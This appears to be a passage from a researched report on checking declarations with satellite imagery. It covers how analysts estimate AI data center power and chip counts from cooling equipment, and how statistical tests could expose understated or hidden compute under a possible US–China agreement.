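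Analysts can use a rival's pictures by checking them against other sources, as Washington Post reporters did with Iranian pictures from the war. Iran had published satellite pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes on US and partner sites, many of which had not appeared in any public count. The reporters compared these with the latest high-resolution Planet pictures they could get and with coarser ones from Copernicus, and the changes matched. They also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures had not shown. In total they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

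American journalists used pictures from Iran, their country's enemy, to correct the US government's account. The method worked partly because large structures are visible in coarse pictures and partly because Iran had real successes to show. At 10 m resolution, the reporters could have missed a small alteration. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that Planet's newer pictures would have let the team be fully confident that Iran's were genuine.

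Sanctions could make this kind of checking harder. They generally bar Americans from doing business with listed companies, so an American analyst who doubted a Chinese claim about an American site probably couldn't buy an image of it from Chang Guang. The analyst would have to use whatever the Chinese side published or buy an image from a third country.

### How to keep the pictures available

Outside analysts can reach conclusions their government dislikes, but they depend on images from companies that may not want to upset that government. In a crisis, such as a serious dispute over a declaration, analysts may also lose access before official customers do. The governments involved might then still have good commercial images while the analysts checking them had none.

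Using several suppliers helps most if they don't all answer to the same government. Suppose each of three suppliers has a one-in-five chance of withholding pictures of a site. The chance that all three withhold them is 1 in 125 if they decide independently, but still one in five if they all follow the same US government request. Analysts who lost access to Planet bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and from a South Korean supplier and resellers in Germany and Australia. All of these suppliers are based in countries allied with the United States. Moolenaar has already urged the Pentagon to press Airbus to restrict its pictures, and Europe has agreed to delay its own. It would be safer to include at least one supplier whose government does not usually cooperate with the United States.

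New satellites could give analysts more sources of images. A nonprofit called Common Space wants to launch one for journalists and humanitarian groups, under a legal system that the US government doesn't control, but it still has to raise the money. *EU explores possibility of creating its own network of reconnaissance satellites* (Kostina, 2025) describes a European plan that followed Trump's suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine. That network would serve governments and might not be open to the public. The Trump administration has cut funding for the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether companies could take over the job.

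An archive of pictures costs less than a satellite, but someone other than the supplier has to hold a copy, because suppliers can also restrict access to old pictures. Vantor's controls can cover them, and in April Planet withheld pictures going back almost four weeks. Planet's older pictures remained available, and both the Post and the BBC relied on them. The parties to an agreement could buy a full set of pictures of one another's territory when the agreement begins, add to it regularly and store copies in several countries. If new pictures then stopped for four months, analysts could compare the last ones before the gap with the first ones after it. They would find any new building still standing, but they might miss something that had appeared and been removed during the gap.

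A customer can also secure access by contract. Germany has bought dedicated time on Planet's satellites for its civil authorities, with the data stored in Europe (Planet Labs, *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract*, 2026). This should protect Germany better than an ordinary subscription, but an American order might still override the contract. The contract also does not help an analyst at a university.

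A treaty could also protect outside analysts. Along with the Cold War promise not to interfere with satellites, it could include a promise not to restrict sales of commercial images of either country, except for a published delay of up to two weeks. The delay would address much of the concern about exposing aircraft and troops, and would barely hinder analysts looking for construction that takes months. Governments would be most tempted to break the promise during a war. But Bellingcat found Europe's unannounced delays by comparing dates, so analysts would have a good chance of noticing a breach, even if they couldn't see what the restricted images showed.

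## How AI data centers are measured from outside

Most AI data centers are far from the places where suppliers restricted satellite images in 2026, so analysts can usually buy pictures of them. The pictures show a large pale building with machinery around it, but not the chips inside. Epoch AI, a research institute that also estimates chip sales, therefore uses the cooling machinery to estimate how much electricity the computers can use, and from that, how many chips there could be.

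Epoch AI opened its public database in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*. A year later, Epoch's *AI data centers* covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). IT power is the electrical power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. With overhead included, the sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

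### Finding the buildings

Epoch usually starts with a tip from a news story, a company announcement, a commercial database or a social media post. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. The analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched the county in Google Earth until they saw a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts also find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

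From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch looks for a combination of three signs:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row beside the building and may have visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

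*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in May 2026, describes a building the size of a data center with only trucks and loading bays around it as probably a warehouse. The federation's analysts had earlier found the silo field near Hami. The study's author had also worked on Epoch's database, so the two sources are not independent. According to the study, analysts need a resolution of 50 cm or better to recognize these features, and better than 30 cm to make out the small fans on some cooling units. Free European satellite images at 10 m are enough to show land clearance and building construction.

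The visible signs of a data center vary by country and company. Substations in China are often inside a building, and in the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors because of the heat. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover this design.

According to the federation's study, it is doubtful that analysts can find large data centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic. They are much less distinctive than a hundred identical domes in a desert. Epoch's finds mostly support this doubt, since they began with a news story, a document or a known site nearby. Data centers below about 100 megawatts (MW) are even harder to find, because some occupy ordinary commercial buildings and go unreported. Epoch warns that these smaller sites add up to a significant amount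 of computing.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on things an analyst can see from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It then applies a simple formula:

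IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. It is more than 1 but less than the site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the maximum power of the whole site divided by its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value.

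One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch's model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By standard engineering conversions, that is 212 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

But the Omaha permit confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW. Dividing the cooling capacity of 210.5 MW by an overhead of at most 1.2 would give at least 175 MW, so Epoch must have made a further adjustment, perhaps because Google installed spare towers or runs them well below capacity. The near-perfect match does not show whether that adjustment is right.

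Analysts also have to identify the type of cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook rows of air-cooled condensers, which have large fans, for cooling towers and calculated a power capacity of 1.5 GW. A cooling tower evaporates water, which carries away much more heat than dry air does, so the same number of fans implies far less power if the equipment is dry. Epoch caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was far too much for a building of that size, but it might have missed a similar mistake that made the estimate 50% too high.

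### From megawatts to chips

The second formula converts IT power into a number of chips:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the most power one chip can draw, according to its manufacturer. Server overhead covers the server's other parts, such as processors, memory and networking. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

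OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because Epoch has published most of the numbers. In March 2026 it considered four of the site's eight buildings to be running. The calculation goes like this:

1. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy.
2. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 MW of IT power per building, or 420 MW for four.
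3. Assume that every chip is an Nvidia B200 that draws 1,200 W. Epoch's combined server and IT overhead for Nvidia's racks of these chips is 1.74, so each chip accounts for 2,088 W.
4. Dividing 420 MW by 2,088 W gives about 201,000 chips.
5. A B200 can perform about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 about 1.98 quadrillion, so each B200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The four buildings therefore hold about 508,000.

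Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gave 509,000 H100-equivalents and 421 MW that month, so these figures are probably very close to the assumptions it used. By November, Epoch AI had raised them to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 MW.

The March result is quite sensitive to its inputs. Using the highest of the six estimates, 190 MW, would raise it to about 657,000, and using a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 would raise it to about 593,000. The six estimates are also not fully independent. Some are direct reports of power, while others come from Epoch's own cooling and chip models.

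The type of chip affects the estimate of computing capacity even more. When the type is undisclosed, Epoch infers it from its estimates of which company owned which chips, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. Epoch assigns 79 MW to every building at Omaha. But it estimates that the first building, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened in 2026, has about 111,000, because Google's newer chips do much more computing with the same electricity.

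Two Chinese sites with practically the same power differ almost as much. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates 32,000 H100-equivalents at one, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 at the other. Epoch assumes that Alibaba uses the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. The table also includes sites in Ulanqab (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, 2026) and Memphis (Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, 2026).

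| Site | IT power | Chips that Epoch assumes | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei, China | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Horinger, China | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 480 |
| Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Colossus 1, United States | 340 MW | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Abilene, United States | 824 MW | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

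Alibaba's Zhangbei data center would look the same in satellite images if the company had filled it with Huawei's 910C chips instead. At the density Epoch assumes for Ulanqab, the buildings would then hold about 94,000 H100-equivalents, three times the published estimate.

### How far off the estimates are

Epoch says that 80% of its IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW means between 71 and 140 MW. About 20 of the 99 sites should therefore fall outside their range, and nobody knows which ones. The range is somewhat narrower than the one Epoch gave when it opened the database, which was 66% to 150% of the estimate.

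The evidence for this accuracy is decent but limited. Epoch has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were very close in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But a good fit was to be expected, because Epoch had already tuned the model with the same reference data after larger initial errors. The product specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. The reference figures also presumably come mostly from well-documented sites, so the model may be less accurate elsewhere.

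A company's own published numbers allow a better test. Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of. In a stock market filing, the company described its first cluster there as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI (2026) took this to mean the power of the servers and multiplied it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. An outsider who knew only the 239 MW and the type of chip, and assumed the same overheads as at Abilene, would have calculated about 114,000 chips, which is 4% too many. The conversion from power to chips seems to work well as long as the analyst knows the type of chip.

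In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compared three power figures for a later stage of the same site. The filing implied at least 830 MW, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW, and the on-site power supply could support about 900 MW. The first figure is server power and the other two are IT power, so they are not directly comparable. Converted in the same way as before, the filing implies about 946 MW of IT power. The cooling estimate is therefore roughly 10% too low, which is still a good result for a method based on counting fans.

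### Checking what companies say

The federation's study compared satellite images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by Khazna, the company building it. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. On 15 October 2024 it correctly announced that it had broken ground. A free satellite image with 10 m resolution, taken the day before, shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which turned out to be the beginning of a road.

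Khazna's later announcements were less reliable. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in late August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The company had also promised to have the data center operating by the third quarter of 2025. It later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the pictures much better. Data centers normally take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so the original promise of 15 months should have raised doubts even without the pictures.

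Musk was also early in January 2026, when he advertised Colossus 2 as the first 1 GW AI data center. Epoch counted enough equipment for only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. With that much cooling, the 550,000 chips he claimed could not all run at full power, even in winter. Epoch expected the site to reach 1 GW by May. In June it estimated 850 MW of IT power, which would come to slightly more than 1 GW with cooling included.

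Pictures can also show that a promised data center doesn't exist yet. One of OpenAI's announced Stargate sites is in Lordstown, Ohio. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* found some cleared land there in February 2026 but no large-scale data center construction.

Khazna and Musk both seem to have claimed more than they had built, which makes sense when a company wants to impress investors and customers. A country under a limit on AI computing would be tempted to understate what it had built. Analysts can disprove an exaggeration by looking at one known site, but to catch an understatement they may have to find an undisclosed one.

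The closest thing so far to an outside check on a legal limit happened at Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site. The company powered it partly with gas turbines, which need permits because they pollute the air. According to the federation's study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025 opponents hired a plane to photograph the site, and the pictures showed 35 turbines, a clear violation according to the study.

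After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July 2025 the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite picture from October showed 12. In 2026 the data company Cleanview also listed 12 turbines at the site.

The critics compared an official number with a picture, published the difference and got a result, which is what a challenge to a declaration would have to do. Conditions were unusually favorable because the permit was public, the turbines stood outdoors where anyone could count them, and the critics could legally fly over the site. According to the study, satellites could have produced the same count. Analysts would need them in a country that doesn't let critics fly over its data centers.

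At Colossus 1, the study also used pictures to estimate the power supply. The local utility had published an annotated picture giving one new substation a capacity of 150 MW. A third substation was about the same size, so the study inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. But the first new substation was actually supplying 142 MW, a difference analysts can't see from above.

### Permits and the missing Chinese sites

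American sites are easier to measure largely because of permit records. Diesel generators pollute when they run, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments put the documents online. A permit usually lists the number of backup generators and their capacities. Some applications also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Analysts can use these applications to learn about buildings before there is any construction for satellites to photograph.

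Permits can also mislead because companies change their plans. The second phase at Fairwater, for example, paused in January 2025. Backup generators used to be a fair guide to a site's maximum power because companies installed enough to run the whole site, but they increasingly install much less at the largest AI data centers.

In China, Epoch has to rely much more on satellite images. It lists no permits among its sources for the company VNET's Ulanqab campus, and it names ByteDance only speculatively as the owner and user of the chips there. At Horinger, the analysts looked for signs that the cooling was running, and saw water vapor above some of the towers and colored smears on the fans. Spinning fans can cause such smears because satellites usually record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. At Zhangbei, some chillers had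 snow in their fan openings in December 2025. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off.

These observations leave large gaps. Epoch counts Zhangbei at its full 169 MW because it expected the remaining buildings to be finished by January 2026. Its latest high-resolution picture of the site is from December 2025, so half of that figure is a forecast that Epoch hasn't checked against a newer picture.

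For Horinger, Epoch found a local government notice that one building had passed its completion checks. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site's four densely cooled buildings have a capacity of 286 MW and that three of them are already running. Epoch compared this capacity with that of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW), and the figures agree fairly well. But Epoch then multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, and the share at Horinger may be quite different.

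As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The 90% range is wide, from 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. At the low end, the database would be missing 70% of the world's capacity. When the database opened, PurePC reported that it covered about 15%.

China accounts for much of what is missing from Epoch's database. In September 2026, 3 of its 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data. *The Build-out* attributes the low number to what outsiders can verify from open sources, not to where the computing is. The database has since grown to 99 sites and may include more Chinese ones. Epoch already accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the list more balanced.

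Epoch estimates that Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab together hold about 236,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk put China's total at about 2.8 million, so the three sites would hold around 8% of it. The comparison is rough because ChinaTalk's total includes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, and China has added chips since. Still, anyone using Epoch's list to check a Chinese declaration would start with a small fraction of the sites.

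Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a separate dataset, lists clusters in China anonymously and rounds their values to one significant figure. Outsiders therefore can't check those entries against pictures, though they can check most of the others.

### Chips, users and heat

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power. By the federation's account, they thought it would be hard to work out the number and type of chips and the power consumption from pictures.

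Earlier views of how well outsiders could estimate a site's power capacity were too pessimistic. Epoch can now estimate it well enough to catch a company that claims 1 GW but has cooling for only 350 MW. But images don't show how much electricity a site is using. Epoch says average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, and two identical buildings could be at opposite ends of that range.

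Heim and Pilz were mostly right about chips. Epoch publishes chip numbers, but it gets the type of chip from sales data and company statements. The federation's study suggests that pictures of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, might show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. This could help analysts estimate the number of racks, but not identify what the owner puts in them.

Images also show very little about who uses a data center. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which belongs to a rival AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* compared the site's appearance in February and June and found no major changes apart from some solar panels nearby. Images also could not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Checking an agreement that limited certain users or kinds of training would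 require contracts, records from inside the data center or some other evidence.

Thermal satellites might help analysts tell whether a data center is running. They measure infrared radiation, as Landsat 5 did over the cooling pond at Chernobyl, and analysts can use it to estimate how warm a surface is. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. Its resolution of up to 3.5 m is unusually sharp for a thermal sensor, and according to the federation's study, it could show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. Epoch already uses thermal images from drones to tell when some data centers start operating, but the drones have to get close.

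A warm roof or a row of hot chillers would be much better evidence of activity than cars in the parking lot. Heat might also reveal buildings like Amazon's, whose cooling is hard to see from above. Repeated thermal images could show which buildings in a large complex had started up, replacing some of Epoch's guesses about the months between the end of construction and full operation.

Estimating megawatts from temperature would be harder. Wind, sunshine and roofing material all affect how warm a building looks, and a cooling tower may look fairly cool because much of its heat leaves as water vapor. At 3.5 m resolution, a fan at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide. The federation's study lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research, so its accuracy at data centers is unknown. Even a perfect measurement of heat would only replace the estimate of power, and analysts would still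 have to find out which chips were producing the heat.

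## Testing a national declaration of AI chips

No international agreement requires a state to declare its AI chips or data centers. The closest thing to a forum for negotiating such an agreement is the dialogue the United States and China set up in September 2026. So far its agenda has been accidents and testing.

In the statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the two countries' AI talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expects the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reports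 that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, and that the governments scheduled another for 27 November.

Declaring chips would be a much bigger step. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a way of reporting incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Similarly, companies would have to report their chips to their government before it could declare them.

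When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might "control or stifle" AI. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

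Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. A chip declaration would give them a particular reason to worry, because an honest list would include smuggled chips and so show Washington where its export controls had failed. An agreement would probably need some kind of amnesty for chips already in China.

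### An understated site

Suppose a state signs an agreement and declares ten data centers, each with 100 MW of IT power, which together hold all of its one million H100-equivalents. These numbers are hypothetical but similar to those of real sites.

Outside analysts measure the cooling equipment at one site and estimate 150 MW. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so assume the same accuracy here. Assume also that the errors are lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low. The calculation then has three steps:

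1. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the error is therefore ln(1.4) / 1.28, or about 0.263.
2. The estimate is 1.5 times the declared figure. Dividing ln(1.5), which is 0.405, by 0.263 gives 1.54 standard deviations.
3. A result at least that far above the truth occurs by chance about 6% of the time.

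The 6% is how often an honest site would produce an estimate this high, not the chance that the state is honest. That chance also depends on what the analysts believed beforehand. Suppose they had thought there was a 10% chance that the site had 150 MW and a 90% chance that it had the declared 100 MW. The estimate is about 3.3 times as likely if the site has 150 MW, so the chance of cheating rises from 10% to about 27%. This would justify questioning the state but not accusing it of cheating.

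Analysts who challenged every site with an estimate at least 50% above the declared figure would challenge about 6 of every 100 honest sites. They would also miss half of the sites that declared 100 MW but had 150 MW, because their estimates for those sites would fall below 150 MW as often as above it.

The two figures may measure different things. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak overhead of 40% can draw 140 MW, so a gap of this size could arise if one side counted cooling and the other did not. The owner may also have installed spare cooling equipment, or equipment for computers that had not yet arrived. The agreement would have to define IT power exactly, including whether it meant the site's capacity or its actual use.

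Estimates for all ten sites would help a great deal if their errors were independent, because high and low errors would partly cancel. The average would fall within a factor of about 1.11 of the truth 80% of the time, so an average estimate of 150 MW would be practically impossible to explain by chance.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the ten sites shared a cooling design that the analysts had misread, as Epoch once misread the cooling at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, every estimate would be wrong in the same direction. If half of the variance came from mistakes common to all ten sites, averaging would narrow the factor only from 1.4 to 1.28, and adding a hundred more sites of the same design would barely narrow it further. One site's electricity records would be more useful, because analysts could use them to check whether the method was wrong.

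### A missing site

The state might instead have described ten sites accurately and left out an eleventh. Observers might initially put the chance of this at 20%. If they then run a search that would find a missing site half the time, and it finds nothing, their estimate should fall only to about 11%.

A second search with the same chance of success would lower the figure from about 11% to about 6%, provided it could find sites the first one had missed. If the analysts bought similar pictures and looked for the same features again, the figure would stay close to 11%.

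The result depends on the assumed 50%, and nobody knows the real value. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but that figure can't replace the assumption. It is a share of capacity, so one giant site counts for more than dozens of small ones. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and news stories led the analysts to them. Most importantly, hardly any of the owners were trying to hide. Finding a data center that a company announced in a press release is weak evidence of how easily analysts would find one that a government wanted to keep secret.

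If observers assumed a 46% chance of detection anyway, they would conclude that a fruitless search had lowered the chance of a hidden site to 12%. If the search really had only a 10% chance of finding a deliberately hidden site, the correct figure would be 18%, only slightly below their starting estimate.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite some evidence on how small a data center satellites can reveal. An image classifier by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look odd beside a fairly small building. Smaller sites can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels.

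Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and the classifier only had to recognize undisguised data centers. Searching a whole country for data centers is harder, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At the density in the invented declaration, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take up an entire 100 MW site.

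They treat 10 MW as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the number depends on the chips. At the densities Epoch estimates for real sites, 10 MW would support about 1,900 H100-equivalents at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei and about 12,400 at OpenAI's in Abilene. If the detection limit for satellites is set in megawatts, more computing can go undetected with each generation of chips.

Splitting a hidden site into smaller ones does not always make detection less likely. If analysts had a 50% chance of finding one large site but only a 10% chance of finding each of ten small ones, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. At 5% each, the chance would fall to 40%. Finding one small site would reveal only a tenth of the hidden capacity, but it would prove that the declaration was incomplete and justify a wider investigation.

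Researchers could measure the chance of detection better than they have. They could choose a region where a utility has given a referee a full list of data centers, ask analysts to find them without using news stories or permits, and count how many they find. The analysts would probably still find a larger share than they would of secret data centers, because the owners in the test would not have been trying to hide.

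### Missing chips

A third test compares the declared number of chips with the number the country seems to have received, without using evidence from the buildings. Suppose the invented state makes no AI chips. Outside analysts estimate its recorded imports from sales and customs data, then add an estimate of smuggling. The ranges in this example are proportionally about as wide as those Epoch gives for its sales and smuggling estimates.

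| | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded imports | 900,000 | 640,000 to 1.26 million |
| Smuggled chips | 300,000 | 130,000 to 700,000 |
| Total received | About 1.2 million | 890,000 to 1.7 million |
| Declared by the state | 1 million | |

The range for the total is narrower than 770,000 to 1.96 million, which is the result of adding the low ends of the two estimates and then the high ends. Adding them that way assumes that both estimates are badly wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if they come from different data.

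The declared million is well inside the range, so the gap of 200,000 does not establish that chips are missing, though a newspaper might report it that way. If the two errors are independent, there is about a 15% chance that the country received no more than it declared. The country could leave out roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents before its declaration fell below the range. That is more than Epoch estimates for all of xAI's Colossus 1.

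Better records of legal sales would help more than the uncertainty in those records suggests. If chip makers gave inspectors exact figures that confirmed recorded imports of 900,000, the range for the total would narrow to between 1.03 and 1.6 million. The chance that the declaration was complete would then fall from 15% to less than 2%, even without new information about smuggling.

A country may have fewer working chips than it imported for legitimate reasons. Some chips fail, some are exported again, and some are stored until a building is ready for them, so a declaration should list stored, exported and scrapped chips as well as working ones. The government should also specify whether it counts chips by location or by user, because two governments using different rules could both report honestly and still count the same chips twice, or not at all. For example, Chinese companies have rented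 American chips in data centers outside China, and TechRadar reports that the United States introduced new restrictions on this in November 2026.

If the missing 200,000 H100-equivalents were running inside the ten declared sites, those sites would need about 20% more power than the state had declared. Analysts could probably detect that difference by estimating the power used at each site, as long as the errors in the ten estimates were independent. If the estimates matched the declaration, the chips might be at another site or in storage, or the import estimate might be wrong. A state could also replace old chips with better ones that do more computing on the same power, without changing what the pictures show.

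A serial number would be much stronger evidence than the subtraction. Bloomberg's reporters traced a rack in Shanghai through a loan filing and a public warranty database. If the state had declared its chips by serial number and that rack was not on the list, the declaration would be incomplete, whatever the national total was. Inspectors could hold the list and confirm whether a particular number appeared, so the state would not have to publish it.

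### How data centers differ from silos

The discovery of the Chinese silo fields makes checking a declaration of AI chips look easier than it is. Data centers are harder to find than silos in most respects, though not all.

| | Missile silos | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | At Yumen, more than a hundred identical domes at regular intervals | Large buildings with cooling equipment, like some factories and cryptocurrency mines |
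| Dispersal | Visible as a group, because the silos formed a grid | Owners can divide the computing among ordinary-looking sites |
| What can move | Missiles, but not silos | Chips, servers and much of the equipment around them |
| Speed of change | Years to build a field | Often 18 to 30 months for a building, and much less to replace its chips |
| Signs of use | A loaded silo looks much like an empty one | Running computers give off heat and draw power continuously |
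| Paper trail | The state makes its own missiles, mostly in secret | A few companies make the chips and many others ship, finance and rent them |

Cryptocurrency mines are a serious source of false alarms because they also run computers day and night, so a search for steady electricity use and heavy cooling would find them too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW and some as large as 500 MW.

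Dispersal matters more if developers can train one model across several places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in this kind of training to let many data centers act as one. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret buildings.

The production of AI chips is far more concentrated than their use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could count new chips before anyone could hide them. No outsider ever had a comparable way to count Chinese missiles. But counting new chips would not account for the millions already sold, which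 a first declaration would have to list.

Koopmanschap and Barten try to set an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. The paper calls them chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, the unit of Epoch's ownership total. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million is also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That limit is very loose, since a million H100-equivalents is about as much as Epoch estimates for Abilene, one of the largest AI data centers in the world. Tracing a chip to a company also doesn't show which building it is in.

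### What the verification proposals ask of outsiders

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for checking an AI agreement. Six included satellite surveillance, and seven included a registry of chip locations. They sorted the measures into 34 categories, such as on-site inspectors, power monitoring and whistleblower protections. None of the categories gives outside analysts a right to submit evidence.

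*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite images and open-source information a minor role, listing them among "various less robust mechanisms" that could supplement its six main layers of verification. Those layers are security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

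That ranking makes sense for most of what Baker and colleagues want to check, which is how states use thousands of chips over months. A picture of a roof can't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model. But they also want to establish that nobody has a hidden data center, and devices attached to known chips are little help with that. Apart from the people involved, the main tool left is national intelligence, which they say has the drawback of being harder for third parties to verify. Outside analysts can supply evidence without that drawback, so pictures deserve a larger role in finding sites than in monitoring them.

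The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has put forward a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips using open-source intelligence, mandatory reports, challenge inspections and other tools. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

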